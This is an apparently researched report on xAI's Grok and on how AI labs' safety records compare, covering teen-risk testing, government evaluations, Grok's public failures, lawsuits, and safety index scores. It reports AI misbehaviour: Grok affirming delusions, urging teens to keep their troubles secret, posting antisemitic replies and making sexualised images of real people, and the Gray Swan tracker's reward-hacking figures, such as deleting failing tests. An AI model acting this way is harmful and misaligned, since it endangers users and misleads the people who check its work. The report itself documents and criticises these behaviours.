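Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the fullest outside assessment of Grok, examines a different danger, the risk to teenagers. From November 2025 to January 22, 2026, the American non-profit, which reviews media and technology for families, tested the phone app, the website and the Grok account that answers posts on X. The testers posed as users aged 13 to 17, with free and paid accounts, and tried text, voice, images, video and the "companion" characters that Grok can play. They tested with Kids Mode, xAI's setting for younger users, both on and off. They rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and advised parents not to let teenagers use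 Grok at all.

The website did not check users' ages, and the app accepted any birth date users entered. Grok also ignored obvious clues to a user's age, such as talk of teachers and classes. Even with Kids Mode on, it produced sexually violent language. In long conversations, the one character that xAI offers to teenagers eventually produced adult material.

Grok's handling of mental illness was worse in some ways, because it could also harm adults. When testers described hearing voices or believing that the government was tracking their thoughts, Grok agreed with them and added new conspiracies. It responded properly only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. When testers said they did not want to talk to an adult about their troubles, it encouraged them to keep quiet.

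Grok's account on X followed looser rules than the app and was more tolerant of stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Anything it wrote there could spread to millions of people at once. On January 15, after a public scandal over sexualised images of real people, xAI restricted photo editing by the account. X and xAI had blamed the images on users' requests and on "adversarial hacking" of Grok. The testers could still get Grok to make revealing images of real people fairly easily, even with a free account.

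Common Sense Media's method is much looser than CAISI's. Common Sense Media does not state how many conversations its testers held or describe putting any rival chatbot through the same tests. The assessment therefore shows that Grok can fail in these ways, but not how often, or whether other chatbots would have failed less. It also predates Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers could not manage, so these failures came up in conversations that an ordinary fourteen-year-old might have. The DeepSeek tests instead measured how well a model withstands people who are trying to break it.

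xAI reports that Grok 4.6 failed on 0.84% of questions about self-harm. Differences in test methods help explain the gap between that figure and Common Sense Media's findings. A test made of direct questions will miss failures that occur when a user jokes about hurting himself, or when a character's behaviour slips after an hour of conversation. Common Sense Media found failures in both situations. But Grok also gave detailed, harmful information when testers asked directly about methods of self-harm. xAI's figure is for a later model, which may handle such questions better.

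Several of the faults were also product choices. xAI sold erotic characters, sent users notifications inviting them back, and relied on a typed birth date to check their age. In early January it responded to the outcry over images by limiting the image generator to paying subscribers, which Common Sense Media described as making money from the abuse. Musk didn't need investors to push him towards revenue, although freedom from their pressure is supposed to let a founder give up income for safety.

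The assessment did not examine whether Grok would help someone make a biological weapon or whether it would resist its supervisors. xAI reports some figures on those dangers in its model cards, and government testers are best placed to check them.

### What governments have tested, and what they tell the public

In May 2026, xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the deal along with similar ones for Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and since renegotiated them, so every major American lab was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

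This access is much deeper than an outsider gets. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where specialists from across the government can compare a model's advice with secret knowledge about weapons. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

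The agreement is voluntary. The announcement gives CAISI no power to stop a release, names no Grok model and includes no commitment to publish results. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came out after the agreement, and CAISI may have been one of the unnamed outside evaluators that xAI says checked Grok 4.6's hacking ability.

American policy treats DeepSeek and xAI differently when it comes to publishing test results. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The agreements with American developers aim at sharing information and at "voluntary product improvements", which companies can make in private. Customers can therefore look up how often CAISI got DeepSeek's models to help with a crime. They have no equivalent figure for Grok, but that doesn't mean Grok is safer.

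CAISI's position has since weakened. It has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. Tom's Hardware reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned a few months later.

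The agency, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. Critics told AP that officials might now alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money. Any test of Grok would then pass through an office close to a president who wants American labs to keep their lead.

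Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money and a longer record. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had about 100 employees in May 2026 and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. The institute shares its findings with the companies, which try to fix the gaps. Computer Weekly reported that protection varies widely between systems. A gap in Grok's safeguards would therefore not be unusual, and outsiders would need to know how large it was.

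The British government has declined to say whether AISI assessed Grok for harms before its launch. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026, the minister, Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, replied that the institute regularly tests models from leading labs but that the government gives no running commentary on which ones, for commercial and security reasons. In March, Narayan gave a similar answer to a second question and added that the government would not reveal which models it had access to. xAI had earlier deleted the institute's name from the Grok 4 model card, so neither the institute nor xAI now tells the public what part the institute played.

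Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how testers got a model to explain a weapon would help others repeat it, and companies might refuse access if they expected public embarrassment. But secrecy also lets a company gain credit for cooperating without the public learning the results. AISI warns that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

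Even private British testing may become harder. In September 2026, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That reason would also apply to xAI.

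## Grok's failures in public use and what former staff say about them

Outside testers searched for faults in Grok, but its worst ones appeared in public on X. In May 2025 Grok filled replies with talk of "white genocide", in July 2025 it praised Hitler, and from late December 2025 it made sexualised images of real people, including children. None of these episodes involved weapons or loss of control, and xAI's safety framework did not cover them. They show how xAI changes Grok, how quickly it fixes faults, and who inside the company can object.

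Grok's account on X replies to anyone who tags it. xAI shapes those replies through the model's training, its system prompt (the standing instructions in front of every conversation), and the code that picks which posts the model reads before answering. Training takes months, but xAI can change the prompt or the code in minutes, so it can fix or cause a fault very quickly.

### The unapproved instruction of May 2025

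On May 14, 2025, Grok's account began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase comes from a conspiracy theory about a plot to wipe out white people. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has often claimed that the country persecutes its white farmers. The replies continued for several hours, and many then disappeared from X.

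xAI explained itself on X the next day. It said that someone had changed the account's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make Grok give a particular answer on a political subject. The change broke company policy, and its author had got round the usual review. xAI did not name anyone. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop staff from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

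If that is what happened, requiring a second person to approve each change would have prevented it. xAI already had a reason to enforce such a rule. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had added it without asking. Three months later one employee could still make such a change without approval. Outsiders cannot confirm who wanted the May change, which matched Musk's opinions. Publishing the prompts was an improvement, though, and few rivals had done as much.

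### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of mainstream news outlets, and on July 4 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. The new system prompt, which was now public, encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims as long as it could back them up. On July 8 Grok's account posted antisemitic remarks. It praised Hitler, wrote about leftists with Jewish surnames, and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI deleted posts and stopped the account from replying in text. It released Grok 4 the next day, without a model card.

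xAI apologised on July 12. It blamed an update to the code that feeds the X account, which it said was separate from the model itself and had stayed live for 16 hours. The update had made Grok copy the tone and opinions of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI listed the instructions it held responsible. They told Grok to reflect the tone of a post, to reply like a human, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

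Devin Kim, who worked on Grok's safety until xAI fired him that September, gives a different explanation in his lawsuit, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). He alleges he had warned his superiors that Grok favoured some racial groups over others. Musk wanted models that rejected anything he considered "woke". According to Kim, xAI tried to cancel out the bias with clumsy instructions instead of correcting it in training, and those instructions produced the posts.

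In both accounts, the instructions were the immediate cause of the failure, but the accounts differ on whether the underlying model was sound. The posts stopped when xAI removed the update, which gives its version some support but doesn't explain why nobody caught the problem beforehand. Users drew out the antisemitic replies within hours, so testing the update on a few thousand real X posts, including hostile ones, would probably have produced them too.

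xAI did not claim in July that anyone had acted without permission. The company had approved this update itself, two months after it promised reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and the update still ran for 16 hours.

### Editing strangers' photographs

xAI had much more warning before the third failure. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, traces the trouble back to August 2024, when Grok's first image tools produced violent and sexual pictures. In February 2025 Musk invited users to post their best "unhinged" sexual content from Grok. By the middle of that year, people on X were asking the account to remove women's clothes in photographs. Branch works for the campaign group Public Citizen and argues that the harm was foreseeable, so he selects the events that support this, but they are matters of public record.

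In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" setting to Grok Imagine, its tool for making pictures and videos. Sixteen consumer and privacy groups asked every state attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*. Their complaint warned that users could make fake nudes of celebrities and private citizens. The Consumer Federation of America, which led the complaint, later wrote in its *Grok CSAM Enforcement Letter* (2026) that Grok Imagine was then a separate app with some obstacles to using real photographs.

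xAI then removed most of that distance between the tool and its possible victims. In December 2025 it gave image generation and editing to all users of Grok on X, according to Virginia's lawsuit, which AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses* describes. A user who saw a stranger's photograph could now reply to it, tag Grok and ask for the person in fewer clothes. Grok would post the result in the same public conversation, where the person's friends and colleagues could see it.

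The response took more than two weeks and came in stages. xAI began in early January with the limit to paying subscribers, which Virginia, like Common Sense Media, sees as making money from the abuse. In mid-January it restricted the editing of real people's photographs and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Reuters found in early February that Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when reporters told it the people had not consented. Virginia also alleges that users could still make such images through the separate app and the website.

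xAI had needed only one evening in July to stop its account from replying in text. It could presumably have switched off photo editing as quickly while it worked on a better filter. It chose to charge for the feature first, so the delay looks more like a business decision than a technical difficulty.

Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked pictures of minors made by Grok. He also said that Grok follows local law and refuses illegal requests, according to News' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). His denial covered only nudity, but most of the complaints concerned a wider range of sexualised pictures, including children in revealing clothes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, contradicted even that denial when she sued xAI the same month. She alleged that Grok had altered real photos of her, some from her childhood,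 to show her naked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She also said that xAI had failed to take the images down when she asked.

The company has blamed users throughout. *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026) reports its fullest response, from November 2026. The company said that people who tried to make such images deliberately broke its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it strengthened those safeguards promptly. It said automated filters now check every request and every finished image. That is the right design if it works as described, but most of it was standard practice long before December 2025.

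### How many images

The figure that officials quote most often, 3 million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies abuse on social networks. X sued the group in 2023 over earlier research and lost in court the following year. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images generated by Grok (Stempel, 2026), used an AI model to help sort them, and scaled the result up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted over eleven days. Other researchers counted different things over different periods.

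| Who made the estimate | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | About 3 million, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children |
| The New York Times | 9 days from December 31 | Sexualised images of women only, out of 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million |
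| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | Sexually suggestive or "undressed" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | A week from December 25 | People in minimal clothing, among 20,000 images it collected | 53% of the images that showed people |

The estimates are closer than they seem when converted to daily rates. The Center's comes to about 270,000 images a day, the newspaper's to 200,000 and Oh's to 160,000. Much of the difference comes from what each counted, since the Center included men and children.

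The estimated total of sexualised images has little sampling error. About 13,000 of the 20,000 images in the Center's sample were sexualised, so the margin of error is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images when scaled up. The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on only about 100 pictures. Sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 18,500 to 28,000. Judging from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19 adds further error, which can't be calculated from the sample size.

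None of these figures is a count of victims. The Center did not look at the requests, so it could not tell whether a picture showed a real woman or an invented one, or whether a user had edited a picture of herself. Branch therefore goes too far when he describes all 3 million as nonconsensual. But the study covered only eleven days of Grok's posts on X, so it missed whatever people made privately in the app. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) adds that nearly 30% of the images of children were still public a week later. X could have removed those images no matter who had requested them, so it cannot blame users for the fact that they stayed public.

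### Regulators and courts

Foreign governments acted first. In early January India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing about obscene images, and X later told officials it had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, and the country's data protection authority opened its own on February 3. The European Commission opened a case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3 in a criminal investigation.

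The US government, by contrast, moved to adopt Grok. Branch reports that the Energy Department was trying out Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, before the department had finished its own risk assessment. Shortly after the image scandal, the defence secretary announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and ordered xAI on January 16 to stop creating and distributing nonconsensual, sexually explicit images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Thirty-five attorneys general from both parties then wrote to the company, asking it to delete the images it had already produced, act against the users responsible and let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their posts (D.C. Attorney General's Office, *Attorney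 General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

The City of Baltimore (2026) sued X, xAI and SpaceX in March under its consumer protection law. People who say that Grok made images of them have filed more than a dozen other suits. One plaintiff, a woman in Wyoming in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images, according to Michigan Public (2026). She also alleges that the company did not properly report suspected abuse material to the national clearinghouse, as federal law requires. In September a federal judge in California refused to move another proposed class action to Texas or put it on hold, but did not rule on whether the claims were true.

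In July xAI sued a user who had allegedly turned ordinary photographs into abuse material, one of the first such cases by a technology company, according to Maruf in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. The same month it sued to block a Minnesota law that allows penalties of up to $500,000 each time someone uses an AI tool for this purpose. In Britain, where the MP Jess Asato is suing over images of herself, xAI argues that obviously fictitious pictures cannot breach anyone's privacy.

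On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Both rely on consumer protection law, so they have to prove that the companies misled customers about Grok's safeguards, which is easier than proving that xAI committed a crime. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product". He cites Grok's published system prompt, which told it to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as signs that someone was underage. Outsiders can check the prompt's wording because xAI promised in May 2025 to publish its prompts. As AP notes, much of the rest repeats what journalists had already found, so the suits add more legal weight than new evidence.

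Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If the court counted one for each of a million Virginians with misleading assurances on their X accounts, the penalty would be $2.5 billion, or about 3% of what SpaceX raised in June. If it counted only pictures of identified Virginians, the total might be negligible for SpaceX.

New Mexico sued on December 1 and went further by naming Musk himself, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. A News reported that Virginia and Oregon had also sued him personally, but AP lists only companies as defendants in those suits. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the state's claim that Grok made abuse material "depicting real children living in the State". The state wants a permanent ban on the practices, the profits from them, and $5,000 for each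 wilful violation.

The most important allegation for the question of founder control is that xAI's management dismissed warnings about Grok. Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026) reports New Mexico's claim that employees, testers and users repeatedly told xAI and Musk that Grok tended to produce explicit images of children, sometimes without a request, and that management then tried to increase this tendency when it updated the model. If the state can prove this with internal documents, it will have the best evidence yet that Musk knew of the danger and overruled people who wanted to prevent it. Infobae notes that a judge has yet to assess the claim and that the state's announcement included no reply from Musk or xAI.

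### What former staff say

Two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge in February 2026 blamed Musk for xAI's approach to safety. One called safety "a dead org" at the company. The other said Musk was trying to make Grok less restrained because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. In January, CNN had cited an unnamed source who said Musk was unhappy about limits on Grok's image tool before the scandal. CNN also reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left.

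Kim's complaint, which his lawyers filed on June 9, 2026, contradicts part of this. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built the system its staff use to collect training data. From December 2024 he reported to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Kim alleges that he repeatedly asked for more safety staff, stronger tests for biological weapons, and training that would make Grok refuse dangerous questions. He says Ba told him that "AI safety is useless" and that AI would kill everyone anyway, and that Ba wanted only to reach superintelligence first.

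Kim's complaint is fairly favorable to Musk. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his directives. Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a programming model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk stepped in. Kim does not specify what Musk did. If the model was Grok Code Fast 1, as the name and date suggest, xAI still released it that month with a dishonesty score well above the company's own limit.

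According to Kim, Musk told Kim on September 12, 2025, that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric (a scoring guide) that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Three days later Ba fired Kim. Kim called Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who objected that there were no grounds for the firing. Ba had Kim end the call and confirmed the dismissal. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back, but Musk did not reply. Most of the safety team left afterwards, Kim alleges.

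Kim's complaint is his own account, and he wants damages, including for shares that he says xAI fired him to avoid giving him. He has reasons to blame Ba. Ba had left xAI in February 2026, and a dismissal looks more like retaliation if it went against the chief executive's wishes. Kim's lawyers filed three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, when bad publicity could hurt the company most. But Kim gives dates and names several colleagues who could contradict him under oath, so inventing these conversations would be risky. The Verge's sources took less risk because they spoke anonymously, and readers cannot tell how close they were to Musk.

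The two accounts may both be right, because "safety" covers different things. Musk could want tests for anthrax recipes, as promised in his own framework, and still regard limits on insults and nudity as censorship. Kim writes that Musk wanted models free of anything "woke". Musk's public behaviour also fits this reading, since he has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity while advertising Grok's willingness to offend.

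Labs that are not shielded from their investors also face such complaints. OpenAI's investors had real influence, but when Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research there in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

### Who could have stopped each failure

By xAI's account, an employee acted alone and broke the rules in May 2025. Founder control had little to do with that incident, unless someone senior asked for the change. In July, the company approved the update to meet a goal that Musk had set in public. In December, xAI chose to open image editing to everyone on X, and it also chose to impose the restrictions that followed. Musk could have reversed the July and December decisions at any time, and no shareholder or director could have forced him to.

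The merger of X and xAI in March 2025 probably made this worse. An independent social network could have suspended a chatbot's account for undressing its users in images, but X belonged to the chatbot's maker. However, Musk already controlled both companies before the merger, so he could have overruled X's managers anyway.

Kim's account suggests that shielding a lab from investors does not ensure that its staff carry out the founder's wishes, a weakness that the theories about founders mostly leave out. According to Kim, Musk favoured testing and had complete power to insist on it, but did not get it for nine months because a trusted deputy disagreed. Musk also runs Tesla and SpaceX and has little time for any one dispute. At a company with an active board or safety committee, Hendrycks could have taken his objection to someone other than Ba. At xAI the only higher authority was Musk, who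 did not answer, according to Kim.

An investor-backed lab might have made the same choices about images. Erotic content brings in subscribers, and xAI announced its $20 billion funding round in the same month as the scandal, so its investors were evidently not deterred. The strongest argument that outside influence would have helped is that it would have sped up the response, because investors who fear lawsuits have a reason to switch a feature off before arguing about it.

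### Rivals' failures

Other companies have made similar mistakes. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay began to praise Hitler on Twitter after users taught it to, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, roughly as long as xAI's faulty update lasted. Microsoft withdrew Tay for good, while Grok was soon answering again. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people for about six months. This remedy was far stricter than xAI's response to Grok's more serious failure in December 2025.

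Children's safety is a problem across the industry. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, after Reuters found that an internal Meta document allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta told Reuters that the examples in the document were mistakes and removed them, according to Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids*. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered children through ChatGPT and misled parents.

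Meta is a poor example of an investor-backed company because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of its votes. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, named Zuckerberg personally in a 2023 suit over child predators on Facebook and Instagram, as CBS News' *Facebook and Instagram are steering child predators to kids* reported. The suit against Musk follows an approach Torrez had already tried on another founder whom shareholders cannot remove. OpenAI is a better comparison, and its case suggests that dependence on investors does not protect children from a chatbot either, though the eight states' claims concern harmful conversations and not a feature advertised for its nudity.

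The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems but thought that Grok "merits special attention", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a law firm's summary. They thought so because xAI had made such images easy to produce and had designed the behaviour as "a feature, not a bug". Virginia similarly argues that most major developers built their products to prevent sexualised images and that xAI declined to.

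Grok's record is bad partly because it posts its answers publicly, where journalists, researchers and rivals can search them. When ChatGPT gives one user a vile answer, usually only that user sees it, so counting scandals exaggerates how much worse Grok is. This is a better excuse for the antisemitic posts than for the images, because publishing the images was itself a large part of the harm.

### DeepSeek's record

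DeepSeek's best-known public failures concern personal data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that one of its databases was open to anyone on the internet and held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot that month because it considered DeepSeek's answers about its use of personal data inadequate. In February South Korea suspended new downloads of the app until DeepSeek's handling of data complied with Korean law. These were careless mistakes by a small company that had suddenly become famous, and they are weak evidence of how its models behave.

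No known DeepSeek episode compares with Grok's images, but that is weak evidence that DeepSeek's models do less harm. DeepSeek owns no social network and has no account that replies to strangers in public. Its own service must follow Chinese content rules, which punish the kind of public embarrassment Grok caused. DeepSeek also can't monitor the copies of its models that people run themselves. If a criminal used a copy of R1 to write fraudulent emails, neither the victims nor DeepSeek would be likely to learn which model had written them.

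## How shielded labs compare with investor-backed ones: expert grades and decisions to pause

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares labs more evenly than a count of scandals can, because outside experts grade nine companies on the same questions. In the July 2026 edition, the newest on the institute's website in early December, xAI and DeepSeek both received an F. So did Mistral, a French lab that depends on outside investors.

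### How the index works

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a company's models before release and how the company treats employees who report dangers. The indicators fall into six domains, which count equally. One domain, "existential safety", covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. For this edition, the staff relied on public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey that they sent to the companies in April. They stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

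The seven reviewers who then graded the companies included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

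| Lab | Score, Dec. 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
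| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small score differences decided some of these letter grades. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. xAI's six letter grades average 0.45 when converted back to points, but its actual score is 0.65, so some reviewers must have given it better than an F even in a domain that it failed.

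Since the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, in December 2025, xAI has lost 0.52 points and DeepSeek 0.55, while the other six labs in both editions lost 0.04 on average. xAI fell partly because the institute added an indicator on serious incidents a few months after Grok's image scandal, and partly because xAI did not answer the survey, as it had for earlier editions. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not reply either. A new reviewer also joined the panel, but that affected every lab.

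### What the reviewers held against xAI and DeepSeek

One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. The company had published nothing on whether its model could do AI research by itself, and it had made little effort to draw out the model's full abilities before measuring them. The panel also criticised xAI's thresholds because the company had no procedure for deciding to hold a model back after a bad result.

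However, the panel was working from outdated documents. The institute's staff told reviewers that xAI's August 2025 framework mentioned no audits, but xAI had replaced it in December with one that provided for them. The staff also described the model card for Grok 4.1, although xAI had published one for Grok 4.20 in April. With the newer texts, the panel might have given xAI a slightly higher mark, but its main complaint would probably have been the same, because the December framework kept the clause that allowed exceptions.

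In April 2023, a month after incorporating in Nevada, xAI became a benefit corporation, with a charter that committed it to having a positive effect on society. In May 2024, the month it announced its first $6 billion funding round, it ended that status without telling the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI still called itself a benefit corporation a year later in a lawsuit against OpenAI. It isn't known whether the new investors asked for the change, but nobody with the power to refuse it seems to have objected.

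xAI did better on openness about how it instructs its models. Only xAI and Anthropic publish the system prompts of their chatbots. Reviewers also noted that Musk personally supported SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. They counted this partly against xAI, because the company itself had been silent on most questions of AI policy and had not acted in line with what Musk said.

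Reviewers had almost nothing to grade for DeepSeek. The staff found no tests for dangerous abilities in what DeepSeek had published about V4, no whistleblowing policy and no plan for monitoring models the company uses internally. They also counted each lab's research papers since 2023 that could help prevent extreme risks. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba four, while DeepSeek, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral had none. DeepSeek does take the unusual step of publishing snapshots of its models from partway through training, which outside researchers can use to study how a model's behaviour develops.

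Investor-backed labs have also had disputes with dissenting employees. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT, though the company said the reason was sexual discrimination. Google employees have claimed retaliation, and a tribunal has since dismissed one of their claims. Devin Kim's complaint against xAI came six days after the panel's evidence cutoff, so it did not affect the company's F for governance.

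### Whether the index measures safety or openness

The most common objection to such an index is that it rewards companies for publishing documents. The institute concedes much of this, acknowledging that it relies mainly on public information, cannot always tell whether a lab does little or only discloses little, and has to assume that official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

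On whistleblowing, for example, the institute's staff scored each company's policy on 29 points, from 0 to 10, and gave 0 wherever they found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, xAI 1.0 and DeepSeek 0.0. DeepSeek would also have scored zero if it had an excellent policy but kept it private. Answering the institute's survey is itself an indicator, so a company that doesn't respond loses marks for that and may lose more for the information it didn't provide. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that many people who care about AI safety would not sign. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

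The grades provide a rough check on how much secrecy explains the low scores of xAI and DeepSeek. The current-harms domain depends least on what labs publish, because reviewers look mainly at outside benchmarks and known incidents. If secrecy explained the low scores, the two labs should do relatively better there, but they do worse. Converted into points, their grades for current harms average 0.35, against 1.54 for the other seven labs. Across all six domains, the averages are 0.56 and 1.48.

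This isn't conclusive, because one scandal accounts for much of xAI's F. Publishing its weights doesn't seem to explain DeepSeek's low grade, since Z.ai and Alibaba also publish theirs and both got a C-.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker tests what models do and gives labs no credit for paperwork. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might delete the test that the program keeps failing. xAI's Grok 4.7 reward hacked in 50.9% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's best models.

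Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was worse than Grok, at 62.8%. Yet other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, with attackers succeeding about 2.5% of the time or less. Part of the contrast may come from comparing a cheap model with flagship ones. Still, Google's models came near the top on one test and near the bottom on another, which makes it hard to attribute a model's behaviour to the company's owners. iAfrica gives no figures for DeepSeek.

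The non-profit SaferAI also grades AI companies, but only on their safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, when xAI had only a draft framework. These ratings agree with the Future of Life Institute's index, but the agreement is weaker support than two independent assessments would provide. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its framework domain, and the institute's panel only assigns the grades.

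### Sorting the labs by control

The simplest way to sort the nine labs is to count only xAI and DeepSeek as shielded. Those two average 0.56, and the other seven average 1.48. But shareholders also cannot outvote some founders besides Musk and Liang.

| Lab | Who holds most votes or chooses the board | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust whose members have no financial stake, which is to choose most of the directors | 2.66 |
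| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation that controls the company | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's two founders, who have long held just over half the votes in its parent company | 2.01 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Shareholders, including public ones since January 2026; division of votes unclear | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A partnership of senior managers that nominates most of the parent company's directors | 0.87 |
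| xAI | Musk | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Liang | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Its founders and private investors; division of votes unclear | 0.33 |

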